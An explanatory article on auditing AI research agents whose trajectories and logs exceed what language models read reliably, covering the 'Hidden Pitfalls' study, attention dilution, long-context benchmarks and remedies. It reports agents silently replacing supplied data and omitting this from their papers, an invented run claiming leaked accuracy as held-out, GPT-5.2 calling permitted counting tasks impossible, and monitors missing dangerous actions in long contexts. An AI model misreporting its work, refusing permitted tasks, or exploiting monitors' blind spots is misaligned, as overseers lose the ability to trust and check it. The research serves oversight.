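# Auditing Agent Trajectories and Experiment Logs Too Long for Language Models to Read Reliably

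## What an auditor of AI-run research has to read

An AI research agent is a program in which a language model plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, reads the results and writes a report. The model works in a loop. In each turn of the loop, called a step, it reasons about what to do next, takes an action such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the computer's output, such as an error message or a table of scores. The trajectory is the ordered record of these steps from task to final output. A run also leaves behind experiment logs, successive versions of the code, configuration files that fix the settings of each experiment, data files and the report. Together with the trajectory, these make up the run record.

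An auditor, human or machine, has to decide whether the conclusions in an agent's report follow from what the agent did. The report is a natural place to start because it is short and readable, but the agent being audited wrote it and chose what to include. If the agent trained forty models and reported only the best one, any record of the other thirty-nine would be in the logs.

### The "Hidden Pitfalls" study

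How much does the rest of the record help? Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured this directly. They studied two open-source systems that carry machine-learning research from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four pitfalls:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, meaning a choice of test datasets that flatters the method;
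- data leakage, meaning overlap between the data that trains a model and the data that tests it;
- metric misuse, meaning a choice of performance measure that misleads;
- post-hoc selection bias, meaning that the system tries many things on the test data and reports the one that came out best.

The team invented a task because existing datasets may have been in a language model's training data, which would have confounded the results. Each item is a string of colored shapes. A hidden rule (say, "exactly three triangles") determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject", and the system has to build a classifier that predicts the label. Because the team controlled the rule and the data, it could set a separate trap for each pitfall.

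In a test of benchmark selection, the systems were asked to choose four of 20 datasets of rising difficulty, listed under random five-letter names. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs where it chose any datasets. The AI Scientist v2 leaned toward easy datasets when the prompt showed the best known score on each, with 47.1% of its choices in the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% without the scores.

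To test for leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a reported accuracy well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would reveal that a system had looked at the test data. Neither system had. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset of it or with data they had generated themselves, which the team had not set out to find. The AI Scientist v2 did this in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of those. The finished papers did not always mention the replacement.

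The metric trap gave the systems two equally valid measures and added noise that lowered scores on one of them. Neither system showed any sign of picking the measure with the higher scores. The order in which the prompt listed the measures mattered more. Agent Laboratory used only the shape-weighted measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, whichever measure the noise had lowered.

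The starkest result was for post-hoc selection. The team took five candidate experiments from a project, ranked from best to worst on every score, and reversed the order of the test scores but not the training or validation scores. Using its internal scoring, The AI Scientist v2 selected the originally bottom-ranked candidate in none of 200 trials before the reversal and in 49.0% of trials after it. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1.0% to 10.0%.

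Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, a May 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, could catch these pitfalls. For each pitfall, it judged 200 projects, half of them affected, and answered yes or no with an explanation. It worked either from the task description, the paper and a list of things to check, or from all of these plus the logs and code. The table gives each score first without the logs and code, then with them. Recall is the share of affected projects that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean projects that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged projects that are affected.

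| Pitfall | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% | 0.48 → 0.75 |

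The auditor did about as well as chance when given only the paper. Data leakage showed the largest gain, which makes sense because a bad data split is visible in the code.

The 74% may not hold in practice. The two systems rarely or never produced leakage and metric misuse on their own, so the team planted cases by hand. For leakage, they rewrote the code so that the training set included the test set and edited the logs to match. An error planted this way may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own. The auditor was also told which pitfall to look for. Half of the projects were affected, which is probably not the rate in practice. If one project in ten had a given pitfall, the overall recall and false-alarm rates in the table would imply a precision of about 22%, so more than three in four flags would be false.

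However, the auditor was a small, fast model from 2025, and a current one should beat 74%. A better model probably couldn't improve much on the 51%, because no reader can find discarded experiments that the paper leaves out. The case for reading the record therefore looks solid, but the record's length makes that difficult.

### How long the records are

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Google estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

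The trajectories in *SHERLOC* (2026), where an agent only has to find the code responsible for a software bug, are among the shortest measured, with an average of 28,600 tokens. *SearchAuditor* (2026) covers failed runs of agents that search the web over many steps. These trajectories average 65,100 tokens and have a median of 39,400, but one in ten exceeds 152,000 and the longest reaches 476,600. An auditor of these runs mostly reads tool output, which makes up about three quarters of the text. The agent's own reasoning makes up most of the rest.

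Neither collection contains research runs. These also involve training models, repeating experiments and drafting papers, so their records are probably longer, and some are probably far longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each handling part of the work. If a thousand subagents each left a trajectory of the median *SearchAuditor* length, the record would run to about 40 million tokens.

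A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for each of its current models (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for a predecessor of Gemini 4, lists up to 1 million.

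Agents can keep working after they fill their context windows, for example through compaction, in which the agent replaces its earlier context with a summary. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists compaction among the features available to developers, and Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" and improving its output with its own notes. Late in a long run, the agent may be acting on a summary of its early steps that omits whatever was wrong with them. If the logging software keeps only the agent's current context, the auditor can't read the original steps either.

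Still, every trajectory in *SearchAuditor* would fit in the window of any of the models above. This allows whole-record reading, in which the auditor gets the full record in a single prompt and is asked what went wrong. The approach is appealing because nothing gets cut and nobody has to guess in advance which parts matter. Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends roughly this for long inputs in general, and calls putting all the tokens into the window "the default place to start".

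A context window limits how much text a model can accept, but the model may not notice everything relevant in that text. An audit therefore depends on the model's effective context length, the input length up to which it still does a given task at a stated level of accuracy. This length varies with the task and the accuracy required. For example, finding one distinctive phrase in a long log is much easier than noticing that two ordinary lines, far apart, cannot both be right. Models tend to miss more as inputs grow, but not uniformly. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), Qwen-7B, a small model, had particular difficulty naming the exact faulty step in very long trajectories on one dataset, but its performance showed no clear relation to length on another.

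The auditor in the "Hidden Pitfalls" study only had to do detection, which means deciding whether a run contains an error. Anyone who wants to repair a run, or to know which of its results are still valid, also needs localization, which means naming the step where the error lies. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and ask for the responsible actor, the earliest decisive step, and the type of error. Localization is hard even with specialized tools. In *TrajAudit* (2026), which deals with failed runs of coding agents, the best method named the exact step in 52.0% of 102 cases.

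Tests of this kind start from a run known to have failed. An auditor may not know that a research run is flawed, because it can end with a good score and a confident report.

### An invented run

In a simple hypothetical run, an agent must build a classifier and measure how well it works on test rows, which are examples set aside for that purpose. The run takes 1,200 steps of about 500 tokens each, or about 600,000 tokens in all, and three of those steps matter.

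- At step 40 the agent saves a data file that contains test rows.
- At step 310 it sets a configuration to train on that file.
- At step 1,150 it reports 91% "held-out" accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that the classifier did not see in training.

The classifier was trained on the test rows, so its 91% score is useless as a measure of how it would do on new examples. But no single step looks wrong. People save files that mix training and test rows for harmless reasons, such as counting missing values. A configuration has to name some file, and the path at step 310 looks like any other. A score of 91% is high but plausible.

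An auditor needs all three steps to see the leak. Without step 40, the auditor has no reason to think the training file was contaminated. Without step 310, the agent might never have used the contaminated file. Without step 1,150, the agent has trained a classifier on all its data, which is sensible for a finished product, and has made no claim about held-out accuracy.

The trajectory would fill about 1,500 pages by Anthropic's conversion. The three steps total 1,500 tokens, or 0.25% of it. Step 40 ends about 20,000 tokens in, step 310 about 155,000 and step 1,150 about 575,000. Neither size nor price rules out having a model read the whole trajectory. It would fit in one prompt, and at list prices the input would cost about $4.80 with Claude Fable 5.2 or $12 with GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI doubles the input price once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

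An auditor can go wrong in reading the record in three ways. First, the auditor can miss a detail. The sign that test rows went into the file may be a single row count in the output of step 40, followed by more than half a million tokens of other text. Second, the auditor can miss a link between files. The contents of the data file, the path in the configuration and the score in the log are in different places, and an auditor can read all three correctly without connecting them. Third, an error's effects can appear far from its cause. An auditor who distrusts the 91% score will naturally look first at the evaluation code near step 1,150, and could find nothing wrong with it, because the test rows got into the file 1,110 steps earlier.

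## Why models miss details in long inputs

The trajectory of the invented run fits in a current model's context window, so the row count at step 40 is in the auditor's input even if the auditor overlooks it. The way a model moves information from one part of a text to another helps explain how it can fail to use a fact it was given.

### How attention works

Nearly all large language models are transformers or contain transformer layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Information passes between tokens through an operation called attention. Each attention layer has several units called heads, and a head performs the same four steps for every token:

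1. The head multiplies the token's vector by three matrices that the model learned in training. The results are a query (roughly, what kind of information would be useful here), a key (what kind of information this token has) and a value (the information itself).
2. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and divides by a constant. This gives each token a score, which is higher when query and key match better.
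3. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. The sum goes into the current token's updated vector.

An attention head draws only on the current token and the ones before it. When the model processes step 40 of the invented run, it has not reached the configuration at step 310, so nothing yet marks the row count as important. The model can connect the two only later, when a token near the end of the input or in its own answer puts enough weight on the row count, about 580,000 tokens back.

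### Dilution

Because the weights add up to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Take a simplified head in which one relevant token scores s units higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all tie. The relevant token's weight is then

e^s / (e^s + n − 1).

The table shows this weight for a margin of s = 10 (e^s is about 22,000) and the margin needed to keep the weight at its 1,000-token level.

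| Tokens in the input (n) | Weight at s = 10 | Margin needed for 96% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 96% | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 500,000 | 4% | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.9 |

The relevant token matches the query equally well in every row. Its weight falls only because longer inputs contain more other tokens, each with a tiny weight. At about 22,000 tokens, or 55 pages, the other tokens together get as much weight as the relevant one.

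The last column grows slowly. Restoring the 1,000-token weight at 500,000 tokens takes about 6.2 more units of margin, and each further tenfold increase in length takes 2.3. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version. If at least m competing tokens score within Δ units of the relevant one, its weight cannot exceed 1 / (1 + me^−Δ). The closer the competitors score, the lower this limit is. A hundred tokens that trail by only 2 units would limit the relevant token's weight to 7%, even if the rest of the input were empty. This is a problem for auditors because logs are full of near-duplicates. For example, the row count at step 40 may be one of hundreds in the log.

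A margin of 10 is generous for a typical head. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gave two small Google models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest scores, which the margin can't exceed. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a margin of 5.7, the relevant token would get 23% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 0.06% among 500,000. But the largest gap in Gemma 7B was 32.7, and a head with that margin could put most of its weight on one token among trillions.

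The same paper proves that in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, every such head must spread its attention ever more thinly as the input grows. The proof doesn't settle whether a million tokens is too many, since a few very sharp heads might be enough. A small experiment in the paper gives more reason for concern about inputs longer than those in training. A single head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 focused its attention cleanly on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as the sets grew larger.

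Unlike the simplified head, real models have many heads and layers, so an early layer can flag a token and a later one can find the flag. Competing tokens don't all get the same score, and training on long inputs can widen the gap between the relevant token's score and theirs. Some models combine attention with other mechanisms, and a model that reasons before it answers has more than one chance to attend to the relevant token. A token with only 4% of the attention weight may still affect the output if the other 96% falls on values that roughly cancel out, so the weight is not the probability that the model notices the token. The arithmetic explains why longer inputs are harder, but tests are needed to measure how much harder.

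### Position and distance

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models of the time did best when it was near the beginning or end, and worst when it was in the middle.

Models do not always do worse on details in the middle of a long input. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested newer models on a simple search for one planted sentence and found no notable difference in performance among 11 positions. Models may still do worse on the middle when the questions are harder.

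One proposed cause is the training data. A text of 10,000 tokens has 9,999 pairs of neighbors but only one pair that spans the whole text, so a model is trained much more on connecting nearby tokens than distant ones. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so their score depends on the distance between the two tokens. In these models, distances that were rare in training produce combinations of angles that the model has rarely processed. Attention heads also draw only on earlier tokens, which may separately favor the beginning of a text because every later token can pick up information from it and pass it on.

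Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They took short problems in math, coding and general knowledge, plus a toy task of adding three out of 50 listed numbers, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate check, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as many as without the filler, but its accuracy at solving them dropped by 24.2%.

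Du and colleagues then replaced the essays they had used as filler with blank space. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% for both Llama and another small open model, Mistral-7B. Next they masked the filler so that the attention heads could put no weight on it. Llama's score on the addition task dropped from 97% to 47% when 30,000 masked tokens separated the numbers from the question. Dilution can't explain that drop, because the model had exactly the same tokens to attend to as in the short version, and only the distance between the numbers and the question had changed.

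In another variant, the blank space came first and the facts sat right next to the question. Llama's performance still dropped by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%. Distance can't explain this drop, but dilution might, since the blank tokens could again take attention weight away from the facts. Distance and dilution probably both make models miss details in long inputs.

Bigger models did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the math problems and nothing on the addition task, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the math. Du and colleagues ran neither the recitation check nor the masking experiment on these models, so the claim that length hurts "despite perfect retrieval" rests on two small models from 2023 and 2024. The finding still matters for audits because a model that can quote step 40 on request may fail to work out what that step implies.

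### Finding a known string

The most common test of long-input reading measures the easiest task, which is finding a string that the question more or less gives away. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester plants a sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects (the haystack) and asks about it. The question and needle share words, so the query and key match closely and the margin is large. Recent models score nearly 100%.

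In the invented run, the equivalent question would be which data file appears in the configuration at step 310. A current model should answer that correctly, and a text search would also find the answer.

Chroma made the test harder in stages. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths. The company sells retrieval software, so it benefits if long prompts work badly, but it published its code for others to check. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the team wrote eight needles that varied in how directly they answered it. The models did well on all eight when the input was short, but as the input grew, they lost accuracy faster on the less direct ones.

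The team then added decoys, such as advice from a college professor, or advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believed. One decoy lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Claude models tended to answer that they couldn't find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. An auditor that makes the second kind of error would blame a step that didn't cause the failure.

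Filler harms performance more when it resembles the target, as the bound on close competitors predicts. *UNREAL* (2026) compares two kinds of filler in a test where the passage with the answer is always present. Passages retrieved by searching for the question did more harm than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as the input grew. The text in a run record is more like the retrieved passages, because most of what surrounds a faulty step comes from the same project and uses the same file names.

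### Finding something by its meaning

*NoLiMa* (2025) tests a harder task, which is to find a passage that answers a question without sharing any of its words. In one example, the model must name the character who has been to Helsinki, and the relevant sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

This benchmark defines a model's effective context length as the longest input on which it keeps at least 85% of its short-input score. By that measure, the models of early 2025 had effective context lengths of a few thousand tokens, even though they accepted 128,000 or more. At 32,000 tokens, most of them scored less than half of what they did on short inputs. GPT-4o was among the best and still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. On inputs of the same length, a model scored 98.5% when the question repeated the needle's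 wording, but 25.9% when it had to make the connection by association.

Chroma points out that 72.4% of this test's question–needle pairs require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model overlooked the needle. But a model that knows the fact when the input is short presumably also knows it when the input is long, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline.

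Small models still have this problem. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same benchmark falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's falls from 30.6% to 4.0%. These drops matter to anyone who wants to save money by auditing long records with a small model.

In the invented run, the corresponding question is whether the agent ever mixed test data into a training file. The output of step 40 may not include the word "test" or "training", only a row count equal to the two sets combined.

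### Combining many items

Some audit questions require combining information from many parts of the input. To find out whether an agent ran forty experiments and reported only the best one, an auditor has to find all forty, keep track of them and compare the total with the report. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around tasks like this.

Half of it is synthetic. The team filled inputs with short items from existing datasets, such as text messages that are either spam or not, and attached a date and a user ID to each. They asked questions about the whole collection: which label is most common, how many items a given user posted with a given label, or whether the mix changed after a certain date. Each item is easy to classify, and the team removed items that two weaker models both got wrong. The other half uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons*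 show, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand.

The table gives scores (out of 100) on the synthetic half, from the benchmark's current leaderboard.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
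| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

To check whether the models were misclassifying items, Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each one. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the models mostly struggled to find the relevant items and add them up. Scores on the real transcripts fell similarly as inputs grew, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 64.7 on a single episode of about 55,000 tokens and 54.1 on three episodes.

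The decline is partly due to the scoring, though. A numerical answer scores 0.75 to the power of its error, and longer inputs have larger counts, so the same percentage error lowers the score more. A model that is always off by 1% would score 0.75 when the right answer is 100 but 0.06 when it is 1,000, even though an error of 1% would be harmless in many audits.

Some models also lost points because they never answered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance while reasoning and returned nothing for 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same for 45%. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 often replied that the task was impossible or impractical. Such a reply is better than a wrong count, because the person who ordered the audit knows that it wasn't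 done.

Setting GPT-5-nano to a high reasoning effort improved its scores on short inputs but made little difference on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens.

### Noticing a fault nobody has described

An auditor often has only a general question, such as whether anything in the run undermines the conclusions. This question doesn't resemble any particular line of the record. For example, it shares no words with the row count at step 40, and the two are related in topic only if the reader already suspects a leak. In the simplified head, s is then close to zero for every token, which is when length does the most harm.

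Bansal and colleagues' two tasks come closest to auditing a long log. In one, they put a one-line logic error into the code of a real software project, showed the model from 5 to 10,000 lines, and asked it to find and fix the error. In the other, they generated a log of bank transfers with one anomaly, such as wrong arithmetic or a payment applied twice, and asked the model to name the type of error and the transaction. They kept the error the same while adding surrounding material. Accuracy dropped sharply with length for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, even though the longest logs had only tens of thousands of tokens. Letting the model reason before answering helped on short inputs, but the benefit nearly vanished on long ones.

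These tasks don't isolate length as cleanly as Du and colleagues' experiments do, because a longer log has more transactions to check and a duplicate payment could match any of them. A human would also find a longer log harder, but the same is true of a real run record. The tasks are easier than an audit in one respect, because the model is told that there is exactly one error, while an auditor has to allow for none or several.

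Sometimes the fault is an omission, such as an agent never checking whether training and test rows overlapped. A missing check has no token, so no attention head can put weight on it. To find the fault, the model has to compare the run with what a sound one would contain. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognize that a given piece of text is missing. Scores on it also fall as the input grows.

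A needle-in-a-haystack score therefore overstates how ready a model is to audit. The test question describes what to look for, and the needle is usually about a different subject from the surrounding text, which can make it easier to find. In Chroma's tests, models found needles about information retrieval more easily than needles about writing among essays, but the needle's subject made little difference among research papers. The faulty steps in the invented run don't stand out from their surroundings in this way, and an auditor has to find more than one of them.

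### Have newer models closed the gap?

Developers now test models on long inputs with harder tasks than finding a single planted fact. In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. In Graphwalks, the input lists connections between nodes with meaningless names, and the model must follow them to find which nodes are reachable from a starting point. Auditors also follow links, such as from a data file to a configuration to a score. However, longer Graphwalks inputs contain larger graphs, so a low score on a long input may reflect the harder search.

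A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another. Bertsch and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, but it scored far below its predecessor, GPT-5, on their synthetic tasks, mainly because of the refusals.

Engineering choices can also help one kind of task and hurt another. To save memory, many systems store keys and values as rounded numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a banking task with inputs of about 10,000 to 64,000 tokens in which rounding left 60 to 120 keys with the same score. The total weight on these keys hardly changed, but the attention head could no longer distinguish between them. According to the report, this does little harm when the target has distinctive content, as in Graphwalks at up to 361,000 tokens, but becomes a limit in MRCR at 128,000 tokens, where the candidates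 differ only in position. An auditor comparing forty nearly identical lines of metrics is in the second situation, and may not know how the provider stores its keys.

Models are improving quickly. The score on Oolong's synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 25 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62 with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is now about a year old, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra probably do better. But Gemini 3 Pro still scored 28 points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, and the invented run is almost five times as long as the 128,000-token inputs. Martin and Roger (May 2026) tested models on longer inputs and a task closer to auditing. They found that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity.

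### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the model restate the evidence before it answers. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out everything relevant from the long input, then gave it only the copied text and the question in a fresh prompt. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B's score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o's gains were smaller. On the harder of two question-answering tasks, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, it didn't improve at 128,000 tokens.

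Restating helps when a model has found the evidence but reasons badly about it. It doesn't help the model find the evidence, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor that doesn't suspect a leak won't copy out the row count at step 40, so the second prompt, though short and clear, won't contain the evidence of the leak.

Narrower questions should help. For example, asking whether any file used for training contains test rows replaces an open-ended search with a search by meaning, which models do better. Luo and colleagues helped their auditor this way by telling it which pitfall to look for. But somebody has to think of the faults in advance, and a checklist can't cover a fault that nobody has seen before.

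Other remedies change the model. Bansal and colleagues argue that more reasoning is a poor fix for dilution, because the attention a reasoning token gives to the evidence limits how much of that evidence it can carry. They instead train the model further, briefly, on the input it is about to analyze. The model processes the text once and stores the keys and values, then trains for a few rounds on short random excerpts, updating only the matrices that produce queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two collections of long-input tasks. The method requires access to the model's weights, so auditors can't use it on rented proprietary models.

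Veličković and colleagues suggest sharpening softmax when attention is too spread out, by dividing the scores by a smaller number (the temperature). A temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, even when that token is the wrong one.

The RoPE study adjusts the position encoding to suit the question. This raises Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions without shared words from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. With or without the adjustment, the model loses about half of its score between the two lengths. The study also tested LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens a prompt by deleting words that seem unimportant. Scores fell below the unadjusted ones, to 29.8% at 4,000 tokens and 13.2% at 32,000. Such a tool can delete the evidence because it shortens the text before anyone knows which parts matter.

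None of these methods has been shown to find a fault in half a million tokens when the model hasn't been given a description of it. The other option is to give the model less to read at a time, by dividing the record, summarizing it, or having a program search it piece by piece.

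## Evidence divided among code, configurations and logs

Most claims in a research report rest on a chain of separate records. To check a claim, an auditor has to notice the relevant lines in those records and then connect them. A shorter input would solve only part of the problem, because the auditor would still have to connect the lines.

### From a claim back to the data

Take the sentence in which the agent reports 91% held-out accuracy. Checking it means working backward through six records:

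1. The sentence in the report gives the number and says what it measures.
2. A metrics file holds the number itself, perhaps with more decimals.
3. A log line shows when the program computed it, and for which saved model.
4. The configuration lists the settings used to train that model, including the path of the training file.
5. The code, in the version that ran, determines what the program did with those settings.
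6. The data file contains the rows that the model learned from.

Records are linked by names, such as labels, paths or version numbers, so an auditor can fail to connect two records when the name changes between them. The same metric may be called "held-out accuracy" in the report, "acc_final" in the metrics file and "val_score" in the code. A text search for any one of these won't find the other two.

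An unchanged file path can also mislead an auditor, because the file's contents may have changed. Suppose the agent noticed the leak at step 700 and saved a clean file under the old name, but never retrained the classifier. An auditor who opened the file afterward would find no test rows, even though the classifier had learned from them.

Some settings don't appear in the configuration, because the program takes their values from defaults in another module. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gives a real example, a paper that describes a three-layer network for classifying the nodes of a graph but never mentions batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers. The paper's code applies batch normalization because that option is on by default.

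In other cases the record doesn't contain the link at all. If the agent trained forty models and five scored between 90.5% and 91.4%, the 91% in the report could refer to any of the five. If the agent kept editing the evaluation script, a log line that gives a score but no code version doesn't show which version produced the score. An auditor can guess from the order of the steps, but can't confirm the guess even by reading the whole record perfectly, because the run didn't save the necessary information.

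### The arithmetic of joined evidence

If an auditor needs k pieces of evidence to expose an error, and notices each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of noticing all of them is p^k. For three pieces, each with a 90% chance of being noticed, this is 0.9³, or about 73%.

| Chance of noticing each piece | All three, if independent | All six, if independent | Possible range for all three, without independence |
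| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 97–99% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 70–90% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 10–70% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% | 0–50% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on assuming independence. If the auditor has a 90% chance of noticing each piece, the chance of noticing all three can be as high as 90%, when the auditor always notices either everything or nothing. It can be as low as 70%, when the auditor never misses two pieces in the same run, because the three 10% chances of a miss then add up.

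The formula's result could be too high or too low. Finding one piece of evidence can lead an auditor to another, which raises the chance of noticing every piece. Variation between runs also raises it. Suppose an auditor notices every piece in tidy records and 80% of pieces in messy ones, and half of the records are tidy. The average is then 90%, and the chance of noticing all three pieces is 76%, slightly more than the formula gives.

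The joint probability may instead fall below p^k because the auditor has limited effort to divide among the pieces. For example, a model that spends most of its output allowance on the evaluation code has less left for the data files. An auditor may also stop after finding something suspicious but harmless.

In the invented run, some pieces of evidence are easier to notice than others. Any auditor will see the 91% score, since it is in the report. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an auditor has a 99% chance of noticing the score, a 70% chance of noticing the path at step 310 and a 30% chance of noticing the row count at step 40. Multiplying these gives only a 21% chance of noticing all three, mainly because the row count is so easy to miss. An auditor could do much better by working backward from the score, checking which file the configuration names and then which step wrote that file.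 If this raised the chances for the path and the row count to 90% and 80%, the chance of noticing all three would be 71%.

An auditor who notices all three pieces still has to connect them. If auditors do so nine times in ten, the 71% falls to 64%.

### Papers that disagree with their code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych's benchmark comes closest to testing this skill on real research. It contains 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real, taken from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers. GPT-5 created the other 543 by making small edits to real code. The model under test gets the paper and the code in one prompt, with a median length of 56,903 tokens, and lists every mismatch it finds.

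Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, the best of 22 models, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. The models were more reliable when they did report a mismatch. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the predictions that matched no known mismatch, and 85.7% of GPT-5's and 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct. A mismatch reported by one of these models therefore deserves attention, but a failure to report any is only weak evidence that none exist.

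GPT-5 found 70.1% of the cases where the code lacked a step that the paper described, but only 51.6% of those where the paper left out something important in the code. This makes sense because a model can check the code for each step in the paper, but code contains thousands of details that no paper needs to mention. An auditor has the same difficulty finding what an agent chose to leave out of its report.

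Some of the successes may not involve combining evidence. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper from the prompt, the eight best models still found an average of 20.8% of the real mismatches, compared with 39.9% when the paper was included. The models could have relied on summaries in the code's documentation or remembered the paper from training.

Newer models do better, and dividing the work helps further. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, tested GPT-5.4 on the 92 real mismatches. A single agent found 58.7% of them, while their system, which splits the job among several agents, found 80.4%. One agent extracts claims from the paper, and another searches the code for each. A second pair picks out notable features of the code and looks for them in the paper.

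| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to check in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents checking in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Full system | 80.4% | 93.7% |

The third method produced many false alarms. Agents reading the code reported trivial details, and agents checking a vague claim assumed one implementation and objected when the code used another. The full system filters out features that don't matter to the paper's contribution and has the agents go back to the paper's exact wording when they disagree. It used only 7% more tokens than the single agent. DeepSeek V4-Pro improved by a similar amount, from 52.2% to 75.0%.

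The gain from 46.7% to 58.7% is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues used a different model to judge the answers and ran their agents in coding tools. The gain from 58.7% to 80.4% comes from a fairer comparison and suggests that a model can follow many more links when it starts from a specific claim than when it has to list whatever looks wrong.

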